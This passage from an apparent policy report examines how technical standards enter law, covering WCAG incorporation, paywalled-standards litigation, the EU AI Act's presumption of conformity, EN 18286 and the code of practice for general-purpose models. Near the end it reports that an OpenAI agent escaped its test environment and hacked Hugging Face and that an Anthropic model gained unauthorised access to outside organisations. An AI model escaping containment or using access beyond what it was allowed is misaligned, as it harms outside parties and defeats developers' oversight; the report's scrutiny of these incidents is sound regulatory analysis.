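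The new dates create a good experiment. A town of 45,000 people probably has about the same staff and budget as one of 55,000, but it has an extra year to comply. Researchers could test both groups' websites before and after April 2027. If small towns prepare early, the rule's effect would look smaller than it was. The department may also change the rule, since it is considering a new proposal on the rule's substance.

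### What happens as the text gets older

Section 508 shows how long an official text can stay in force after the technology it was written for has changed. The Access Board, the federal agency responsible for the standards, issued the first version in December 2000. It wrote its own list of web requirements, partly modelled on the 1999 edition of WCAG, instead of incorporating WCAG itself. W3C replaced that edition in December 2008, after the first iPhones had gone on sale. The board didn't update its standards until January 2017, and agencies had another year to comply.

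The 2017 revision incorporated WCAG 2.0, which was already eight years old. W3C published version 2.1 less than five months after agencies had to comply. It added requirements that matter on phones, such as letting people use a page whichever way they hold the screen. When the Department of Justice incorporated version 2.1 in April 2024, version 2.2 had already been out for six months.

A fixed edition can also confuse the people who have to follow it. The official page for the 2018 edition now carries a banner reading "This version is outdated!", although the law requires that version. W3C can still change the explanatory pages linked from the standard at any time, and the Department of Justice argues that these pages alter the requirements without public notice. That seems overstated, because W3C presents the pages as guidance, but a government preparing for a lawsuit might reasonably worry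 about how a court would treat them.

Outdated standards in law have harmed web accessibility less than these dates suggest. Six simple types of error, such as faint text and missing image descriptions, made up 96% of the errors that WebAIM detected in 2025, and WCAG 2.0 already covered all six in 2008. Updating the law faster therefore wouldn't fix most of these errors.

Tests of AI models would probably become outdated much faster than web accessibility standards. Blind visitors to a website still need image descriptions, as they did in 2008, but a capability test stops being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks. It may also miss the most dangerous things that newer models can do. A rule drafted in early 2023 would probably have specified tests for chatbots that answer questions and barely covered agents that can work on a computer for hours. Even a two-year gap between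 updates could leave developers running a test that is no longer useful.

A legislature could avoid this by incorporating a process standard, because an instruction such as "assess the model's risks and record the results" rarely needs updating. But process standards are also the easiest to satisfy with paperwork alone. The requirements that are hardest to fake, such as a specific test with a passing score, need the most frequent updates.

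Texas's defence stays current because it follows NIST's latest profile, but this lets NIST set the conditions. As a compromise, a statute could impose the duty to test and let a regulator replace the named test through a short public consultation.

Incorporation has another drawback for AI tests, because an agency must tell the public how to get the incorporated text. If that text included the test questions, developers could train their models on them, and a good score would mean little. An agency could incorporate the testing procedure and keep the questions secret, but developers would then have to trust the evaluator to choose fair ones.

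### Can the law sit behind a paywall?

Many standards bodies sell their standards, so people may have to pay to read a text that binds them. In the United States, disputes over access to these standards have mostly been about copyright. Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit, posted standards that governments had incorporated into law, and three standards bodies sued it, including ASTM International, which writes standards for materials and products. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that posting the incorporated standards for non-commercial purposes was fair use, an exception to copyright.

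A second appeals court has since sided provisionally with UpCodes, a for-profit company, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). UpCodes lets anyone with an account read building standards free and charges for extra tools. It had posted ten ASTM standards that were part of Philadelphia's building law through a 2018 model code. The court refused to order UpCodes to take them down while the case continues, because it found that UpCodes would probably succeed in showing fair use.

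ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards. That weakened its claim of lost sales, since a customer who wants the current edition can't get it from UpCodes. The court accepted that serious losses could discourage ASTM from writing new standards, which would harm the public. But the court had no figures on how much of ASTM's revenue came from standards incorporated into law.

In *James Elliott* (2016), an Irish builder sued the supplier of the crushed stone it had used under a Dublin youth centre after the floors were damaged. The EU's highest court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law because of its legal effects, even though a private body wrote it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), which concerned four standards on toy safety and nickel, the same court relied on that status to find an overriding public interest in disclosure. It annulled the Commission's refusal to release the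 standards.

In *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC stressed that the court had not abolished copyright in harmonised standards, although the applicants had wanted it to, and that copyright may still limit how people reuse a released document. The statement credits the system's success to experts' voluntary contributions and doesn't mention lost sales. But sales help pay for the organisations that run the committees, so if the public can read standards for free, governments or industry may have to replace that income.

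Standards written into law should be free to read, since people should be able to read the law, but free access doesn't produce compliance by itself. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) have always been free, and nearly every popular website still fails to meet them.

### Do any AI laws work this way?

The best-known AI laws in the United States and Europe don't make a dated technical standard compulsory by reference. Texas's law uses NIST's profile only as part of a defence. Colorado's original act went further and required companies using high-risk systems to have a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable one, but it didn't make any single framework compulsory. New York City wrote its own calculation for bias audits. The EU AI Act lets companies comply without using a harmonised standard.

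A legislature that wanted to incorporate an AI standard today would have poor options. NIST's framework is free, but incorporating it would mostly require companies to set their own risk tolerance and write it down. ISO/IEC 42001 is also a process standard, and readers have to buy it. A test protocol with a passing score would give a regulator a more definite requirement to enforce, if experts could agree on the score and the government could replace the test as quickly as new models made it obsolete.

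## What does the EU's presumption of conformity do for AI standards?

The presumption of conformity makes it easier for a company to prove that it complies with the EU AI Act, but nobody yet knows whether it changes what companies do. If a company follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The first citation for the Act came only in October 2026, and the duties that standard covers don't apply until December 2027. So far, the visible effects are on the standards themselves and on the law's timetable.

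### From a request to a presumption

A standard goes through five steps before it gives a company any legal advantage:

1. The Commission asks the standards bodies for it. CEN and CENELEC received the first request on AI in May 2023 and a revised one in 2025. It covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
2. A joint committee of the two bodies, called JTC 21, drafts the text. Its experts join through their national standards bodies.
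3. Anyone can comment on the draft, and the national bodies then normally hold a final vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished text against the Act and its own request.
5. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

European Commission officials follow the drafting closely. Seven attend JTC 21 as observers, who explain the law to the experts but do not write the text or vote. The Commission described this arrangement in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In February 2025, about a dozen officials also reviewed every draft and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Under the criteria the Commission uses for its final check, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible.

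If a provider (the Act's term for a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market) follows a cited standard, the burden is on public authorities to show that the system does not conform, according to the European Commission's guidance on AI standards. The Commission's statement to the Ombudsman that manufacturers are "automatically deemed compliant" is a little too strong, because authorities can still disprove conformity. EU governments and the European Parliament can also object to the standard itself, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

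Under the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), the presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". An annex to each cited standard shows which clauses correspond to which parts of the Act.

Article 40 also allows a presumption of conformity for general-purpose AI models, but the standards now in preparation are for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring or policing. Developers of the most capable models therefore have no harmonised standard to follow for the models themselves, only a code of practice, which gives no presumption.

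### When a standard replaces an outside assessor

For some systems, whether a provider follows harmonised standards also determines who checks compliance before sale. Article 43(1) of the Act covers high-risk biometric systems, such as software that identifies people at a distance or infers their emotions. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards for the Act's technical requirements may assess itself. If it has applied them only in part, or if none exist, it must hire a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body needs to examine only the restricted part.

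A similar rule applies to AI built into regulated products. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows the harmonised standards for that product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, lets a manufacturer of a high-risk product under these laws keep that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or a substitute from the Commission, covering all of the AI Act's technical requirements.

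Providers of most other high-risk systems, including hiring software, assess their own compliance even if they don't follow a standard. The presumption helps them only if an authority later questions their compliance, so it gives them a weaker reason to adopt the standard.

The rule for biometric systems gives providers a much stronger incentive to follow the standards, because an outside assessment costs money and can delay a release. But the reward for following them is less scrutiny, and the provider judges for itself whether it has applied them fully and can therefore skip the assessment. New York's employers could similarly decide for themselves whether the bias-audit law covered them, and most of those that answered researchers said it didn't. A European authority can reject the provider's judgement after a biometric system is sold, but only if it investigates.

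### The fallback if standards fail

The Commission can also write technical rules itself, which the Act calls common specifications. *Article 41* allows this only if the Commission has asked for a harmonised standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, or produced a text that doesn't fit the request or does too little to protect fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard that the Commission has cited or expects to cite within a reasonable time.

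Providers that follow common specifications get the same presumption. The specifications are slightly harder to ignore than a harmonised standard, because a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a standard for the same requirements, it repeals the specifications.

In theory, this threat gives the standards bodies a reason to deliver on time. But in February 2026, when the standards were already late, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning any common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

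### EN 18286 and a provider of hiring software

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. The draft entered public comment on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. That month CEN and CENELEC also agreed to let late AI standards skip the final vote if the vote at the comment stage was favourable. They approved EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's Implementing Decision 2026/2274 brought the presumption into effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. For the three months between those dates, EN 18286 had no more legal force than any other recommended standard. The process took nearly three and a half years from the first request.

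A quality management system is a company's set of procedures for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring its products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announces that the standard "changes everything", which is a stretch. Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, and suppose that it follows EN 18286 in full:

| Part of the AI Act | What the provider must do | Presumption from EN 18286? |
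|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1) | Run a quality management system | Yes |
| Article 11 | Keep technical documentation | In part |
| Article 9 | Find risks to people and reduce them | No |
| Article 10 | Use suitable data and check it for bias | No |
| Article 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | No |
| Article 15 | Reach appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No |

Suppose the software ranks women lower if they have taken a career break. The provider followed its written procedure for bias testing, recorded the result and had a manager approve the release. If an authority claims that the provider's quality system is inadequate, the authority must prove it. But if the authority asks whether the data were suitable or the rankings accurate, EN 18286 gives the provider no presumption of conformity, and the provider must defend the product with its own evidence.

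The distinction is easy to miss because a quality management system must include procedures for managing risks and data. The provider can presume that it has the right kind of procedure for finding risks, but not that it has reduced those risks enough to satisfy Article 9. A customer who sees "complies with EN 18286" in a brochure could easily think the claim is about the software.

The "yes" in the first row is open to doubt because the presumption may not cover Article 17. Article 40 grants it for the requirements in one section of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and that section ends at Article 15. Article 17 is in the next section, on the duties of providers. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request more standards that support a presumption for both sections, so the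 legislature apparently assumed that Article 17 was covered, but it left the original sentence granting the presumption unchanged. An authority would probably not raise this point against a provider that had relied on the Commission's citation, but if somebody did, a court might have to settle it.

A quality management standard fits awkwardly into the EU's system of harmonised standards, partly because the EU built that system around products. The Commission's checklist says that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources, but a quality management standard is mostly about the company.

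### Late standards delayed a binding law

The amending regulation postponed the high-risk duties only about a week before the first of them were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, now have until December 2027, 16 months longer than before. Providers of AI tied to regulated products have until August 2028, a year longer than before. The European Union said the main reasons were delays in producing standards and other guidance and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

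The first reason is legally odd, because a provider could have met the Act's requirements in August 2026 using its own methods. But the legislature evidently thought too many companies would struggle to do so at a reasonable cost, a view the EU's highest court had already taken of harmonised standards in general. An optional standard was therefore important enough in practice to delay the mandatory law it was meant to support.

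This gives companies on the drafting committee an incentive to delay, since late standards benefit providers that dislike the Act's duties. There is no public evidence that anyone on JTC 21 slowed the work for this reason. Getting more than two dozen countries to agree on standards for a new technology would probably have taken years anyway.

As a result, there is no record yet of compliance with the high-risk duties. A company that follows EN 18286 today does so voluntarily, perhaps to prepare for those duties or because its customers ask. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the December 2027 deadline, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A provider of hiring software therefore has a reason to release its next version in November 2027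 instead of January 2028. Researchers who find old practices in a product on sale in 2028 will have to check when it first went on the market before they count those practices as a violation.

### A precedent from wireless devices

The EU has already cited one set of software security standards with serious gaps. Under the Radio Equipment Directive, internet-connected wireless products such as cameras, toys and routers had to meet new cybersecurity requirements from 1 August 2025. The EU had postponed that date by a year, largely because the standards weren't ready. The standards were the three parts of EN 18031, on protecting networks, personal data and money. The Commission cited them in January 2025 but attached restrictions:

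- If a user can choose not to set a password, the relevant parts of the standards give no presumption.
- For some toys and childcare products, the standards give no presumption on access control unless parents or guardians can control access.
- For devices that handle money, the standard's criteria for secure updates are not enough by themselves.

These restrictions affect who checks the product, because a manufacturer that can't rely fully on the cited standards for these requirements must go to a notified body. For example, the maker of a camera that works without a password can change the setup so that every buyer has to choose one, and then declare its own compliance. Or it can keep the option of using the camera without a password and pay for an outside assessment. Most makers would probably prefer to change the setup, which improves the product and costs little.

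There appears to be no published count of how many manufacturers changed a product, hired a notified body or ignored the problem. Researchers could check for product changes by buying cameras made before and after August 2025 and trying to use them without a password. They would need to allow for Britain's device law, which banned universal default passwords in April 2024 and could have prompted some of the same changes.

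EN 18031 is a partly encouraging precedent because it combines a review of documents with tests of whether the security features exist and work, so a manufacturer that really follows it has to examine the device. The Commission also refused the presumption where the text was too weak, even with the deadline six months away. It could do the same with an AI standard, but any condition it wrote about whether a hiring tool is accurate enough would be much more complicated than "the user must set a password."

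### Who writes the AI standards?

Companies have more reason to care what a standard contains once it can protect them in a dispute with a regulator, and they will prefer requirements they already meet. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, counted the members of JTC 21 in a report covered by Euronews (2025). Of 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Civil society accounted for 9%. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two.

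The Commission disagrees, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. The two results may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If all 24 consultants in the campaign group's count had described themselves as independent, companies would make up only 38% of the committee. The classification matters because a consultant may be working for a client whose name the other members don't know. Outsiders can't easily check either figure, since the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission says that even its own officials can see only which national body appointed each expert on that platform, not who employs them.

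A headcount is also a crude measure of influence, because national bodies cast the final votes and a few active people may write most of a draft. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group for the standards on risk management and quality management. Trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC says that it and its experts worked on EN 18286 from the beginning. But years of meetings are much harder for such groups to fund than for a company like Microsoft. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000 for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part.

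Companies help write the standards partly for practical reasons. The Commission argues that the work needs people who know how to build AI systems, and that companies are the main users of the standards. A standard written without companies could easily require tests that nobody can run.

It is much harder to establish whether companies have diluted the texts. EN 18286 consists of procedures and sets no safety threshold, but that isn't good evidence of lobbying, because Article 17 itself requires procedures. The standards on accuracy and robustness will be a better test. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number, and one general standard can't sensibly set the same error rate for a CV filter and a border-control system. The standard could still require each provider to set its own threshold before testing, justify it and report whether the system passed.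 If it only required providers to consider accuracy and document their reasoning, they would gain a legal advantage for very little work.

The prospect of citation can also make a standard stricter. The Commission rejected the existing ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for Article 17 because it treats risk differently from the Act and its management system has a different overall aim. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard around the Act's requirements, although adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have saved a great deal of time. The Commission would have had much less power to insist on a new standard if the text had been only a recommendation.

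### The dispute over openness

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make the committee's minutes and working documents public. These demands resemble the rules for the expert groups that advise the Commission on legislation.

The Commission's position on its own role had shifted by the time it replied. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) had told the campaign group that it was "not responsible for the content" that the standards bodies produce. In February 2026 it said that this quotation was incomplete, and accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. It still refused most of the demands, for three main reasons:

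- A standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the court ruling that gives the public access to cited standards doesn't extend to drafts and minutes.
- Releasing the preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.
- Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applied to JTC 21, that rule would exclude the companies that build AI systems.

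CEN and CENELEC replied that their rules restrict working documents to participating organisations, but that anyone can comment on a completed draft. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

The argument about conflicts of interest is a good reason not to copy the expert-group rules in full, but it doesn't count against publishing affiliations. An engineer from Google can contribute just as well if the public knows where she works. The argument about legal status is weaker than it sounds, because the experts make most of the important choices before a standard is cited, and a right to read only the cited text lets the public in after that. European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and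 accountability*, that the court hadn't decided whether the public interest in access might also cover agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

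The Commission's replies all predate that decision, and the Ombudsman's suggestions don't bind it. The Commission does have some leverage over the standards bodies, because it funds part of their work, writes the requests and decides which standards to cite. In its 2025 request, it already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved different groups. In a future request, it could also ask for the experts' employers and clients. With that information and the successive drafts, researchers could see whether a demanding test was dropped from a standard, at what stage, and which companies had people taking part.

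## Has the EU code of practice changed what makers of general-purpose models do?

There is little evidence so far that the EU's code of practice has changed how developers make their models safe. Most large Western developers signed it, but the best available study measured them at about the time they signed, and signers send their most detailed reports only to the regulator. The regulator could not enforce the underlying law until August 2026. Since then it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and in early December it was reportedly preparing its first formal investigations.

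### A voluntary way to meet binding duties

Article 53 of the AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluating them, reducing severe risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. These duties apply whether or not a company signs the code of practice.

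The code describes one way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, where EU governments are represented, have since endorsed it as adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act lets developers rely on the code to show compliance until a harmonised standard covers the same duties.

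Signers don't get a presumption of conformity, although many summaries say they do. Following the code is an accepted form of evidence, but under the code's own terms it isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, could in principle agree that a signer kept every commitment and still find that it broke the Act. Such a finding would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier judgment that the code was adequate.

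Signing the code still has considerable practical benefits. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office concentrates on whether signers follow the code, and it promised not to treat gaps soon after signing as broken commitments. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them one by one with the code's measures. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

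Most of these benefits are Commission policy, which is much easier to change than the Act. Signers can also withdraw at any time, or leave out a chapter and lose the benefits for that part.

### What the safety chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments. A developer preparing a new model would roughly do the following:

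1. Write a safety framework and keep it up to date (Commitment 1).
2. Identify the severe risks, which must include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and then analyse them (Commitments 2 and 3).
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, and hold the model back if they aren't (Commitment 4).
4. Add safety measures and protect the model from theft (Commitments 5 and 6). *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the code's examples of safety measures, such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests and giving only vetted users access at first.
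5. Send the AI Office a report on the model, covering the risks and the reasons for releasing it (Commitment 7).
6. Assign responsibility for risk inside the company, report serious incidents and keep records (Commitments 8 to 10).

The code's safety chapter is stricter than NIST's framework in one important way, because signers promise not to go ahead if they find an unacceptable risk. But each signer also writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. The AI Office can object that these criteria are too lax, which gives the chapter more force than a purely private framework, but to do so the Office would need its own view of how much risk is too much.

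Companies that signed the code publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce risks, so outsiders see little of what they do to comply.

### Commitment 8, on paper and in practice

Commitment 8 covers who inside the company is responsible for severe risks. In October 2026 the European Commission published a report on how to interpret it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The commitment's three measures require the company to define and assign four responsibilities, to give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy attitude to risk.

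The table sets out the four responsibilities. The examples in the second and third columns are illustrations, not the Commission's.

| Responsibility | How a company could meet it on paper | What would show real practice |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company handles risk | Add the task to a board committee's written duties | Minutes in which the committee questioned or delayed a release |
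| Ownership of the risks from particular models | Name an executive for each risk | Decisions by that executive that cost the company something |
| Support and monitoring | Appoint a chief risk officer | An officer who doesn't also run product development, and whose objections changed plans |
| Assurance that the process works | File an annual internal audit | Auditors who repeated some tests, and faults that the company then fixed |

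A developer could fill in the second column in a week. A regulator might still give the developer credit for it, as American courts gave employers credit for equal-opportunity offices that had no power.

The Commission's report concentrates on the first measure because that measure needs the most clarification. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law, the purpose of the rule and *effet utile*, the EU principle that a rule should be read so that it has a real effect. That principle counts against accepting job titles alone, because a risk officer with no influence would make the measure pointless. The report also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist. The checklist should help developers that don't know what to do, but a less willing developer can also use it to see exactly which documents to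 produce.

The second measure is easier to verify because the use of computing power is recorded. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very capable AI. *Fortune* reported the following year, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. Logs of who used the computers would have shown whether this was true, while an organisation chart would have made the team look well supported either way.

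The third measure, on attitudes to risk, is the hardest to check from outside. Staff are probably the best source, since one informed employee can reveal more than written policies, as MORSECORP's head of security showed. The AI Office opened a secure channel for whistleblowers when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

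### Who signed, and who refused

Some 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. The Commission's list of full signatories shrank from 28 in April 2026 to 21 by September 2026, with eight names removed and one added. The Commission gave no reason for the departures, but none of the eight was a leading developer, so the shorter list doesn't mean that major companies are abandoning the code.

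xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a statement quoted in part by The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, it said that it supported AI safety, but it objected that other parts of the Act and code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. In the copyright chapter, signers promise among other things that their crawlers will obey robots.txt. xAI must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

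Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The first complaint is odd, because a company that refuses the code gives up the clearest available route to compliance. The second is more serious, because if the code goes further than the Act, signing means accepting extra work in return for a smoother relationship with the regulator. A company with a large legal department might reasonably prefer to argue about the Act itself. No major Chinese developer appears on the Commission's list of signatories either.

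The pattern of signatures fits what happened with purely voluntary commitments. Companies that already had safety frameworks could accept the safety chapter with modest extra work, and xAI did not sign the chapters it disliked.

### Do signers behave differently?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the closest thing to a systematic comparison of developers that signed the code and those that did not. It scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, and signers averaged 11.2 points more than non-signers.

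That gap is very weak evidence of the code's effect. Companies chose their flagship models in May 2025 and prepared their reports in May and June, before the code was published. They could add or correct information until September, but most of what the researchers measured was in place before anyone signed. IBM also accounts for much of the gap. It scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and without it the signers' lead falls to about four points.

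Whom a company sells to seems to matter more than whether it signed the code. Developers that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as those serving both businesses and consumers, probably because business customers ask harder questions. AI21 Labs, which isn't on the Commission's list of signatories, came third with 66. Mistral signed but scored zero on the 34 indicators covering matters such as training data and computing power. The researchers saw little effect of policy up to that point.

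The index is more useful as a baseline. Neither Mistral nor xAI had disclosed at what level of risk it would hold back a model, and both have since accepted a chapter of the code that requires them to define such levels. A later edition could show whether signers changed in ways that other companies didn't. The researchers would need to keep their questions consistent, but they carried over only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged from 2024. The index would also still measure only what companies disclose.

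Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data whether or not they signed the code. The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025, and the duty has applied to new models since August 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models.

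Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish summaries, so some missing summaries were lawful. Even so, the summary was mandatory and the ready-made form was only six pages long, yet the largest companies mostly hadn't filled it in. Filling it in honestly could be expensive for a company facing copyright lawsuits, since the summary might help the people suing it. It probably also mattered that, without enforcement, a breach had almost no consequences that year.

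### A year of duties without powers

The AI Office couldn't demand documents or impose fines until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the gap gave developers time to work with the AI Office on meeting the requirements.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission meant to rely in the meantime on alerts from a panel of independent experts. The panel evidently wasn't ready for most of that time. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement in summer 2026, it said the panel had only recently held its first meeting.

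The AI Office spent the year talking to developers in what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these as the Commission's preferred way to assess compliance, even now that it has formal powers. The page also says the dialogues were meant to improve how developers assess and reduce severe risks. They may well have done so, but the Commission hasn't published what any developer changed as a result.

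If the dialogues fail, the AI Office can now demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require safety measures, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. The 3% figure is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million.

For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million. If we use that as the loss in the toy model and ignore the difference between currencies, real testing becomes cheaper than empty paperwork once checks expose the paperwork more than 0.5% of the time. The incentive is that strong only if the AI Office imposes the maximum fine whenever it catches somebody. The Office prefers to start with a conversation, so a developer might expect a first failure to lead only to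 some meetings and a promise to improve. These conversations could still work well with companies that want to comply and are unsure how, but they are much weaker against a company that has decided to delay.

### From questions to possible investigations

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions on their Article 55 duties.

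Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, targeting those that hadn't published a training-data summary or hadn't answered informal questions. The Commission didn't name these companies, but some must not have signed the code, because it had fewer signatories than that.

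These questions get closer to what developers actually do than a request for a policy would. Developers still supply the answers themselves, but they can now be fined for giving inaccurate information. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

The first hard cases involve two companies that signed the code, OpenAI and Anthropic. In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests covered, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

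In November the Commission asked both companies for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers about changed practices are the most likely to provide evidence about behaviour, if the Commission ever publishes them.

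Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The incidents show that a developer can sign the code's safety chapter and still fail to contain a model. The code could still be useful, since nobody knows how many other incidents it may have prevented.

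It is also unclear whether the Act covers the two incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission could instead treat them as failures of risk assessment. The code asks signers to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, so it may cover more than the Act. But the AI Office can fine a company only for breaching the Act, so if the exemption applies, a signer that broke the code during testing might face no penalty.

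### Can the AI Office check what developers tell it?

In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results, and to use all of its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

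The criticism's starting point seems right. A developer reports how much computing power it used, evaluates its own model, decides whether the risk is acceptable and writes the report. The code calls for outside evaluators in many cases, but the developer generally chooses them, as Gujarat's plants once chose their auditors.

A Polish member of the European Parliament, Piotr Müller, separately asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU's cybersecurity agency also helps. The expert panel has 60 members, but the European Commission notes that most work in academia, so they can't be full-time inspectors. In October the panel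 held a special meeting on models escaping control.

Forty people is a small unit for such technical work, but a large one for the number of companies it oversees. If ten developers had models with systemic risk, the unit would have four people for each, far more attention than New York's regulator gave to employers' hiring tools. The number of staff probably matters less than what they do. By reading reports, they would mostly learn how well developers write them, but even a few people rerunning a sample of each developer's tests could find out whether the results were true. The AI Office has had the power to demand the access this requires since August, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg that in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases the Commission had "only sent requests for information".

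## What happens when the law holds a developer to the safety framework it wrote itself?

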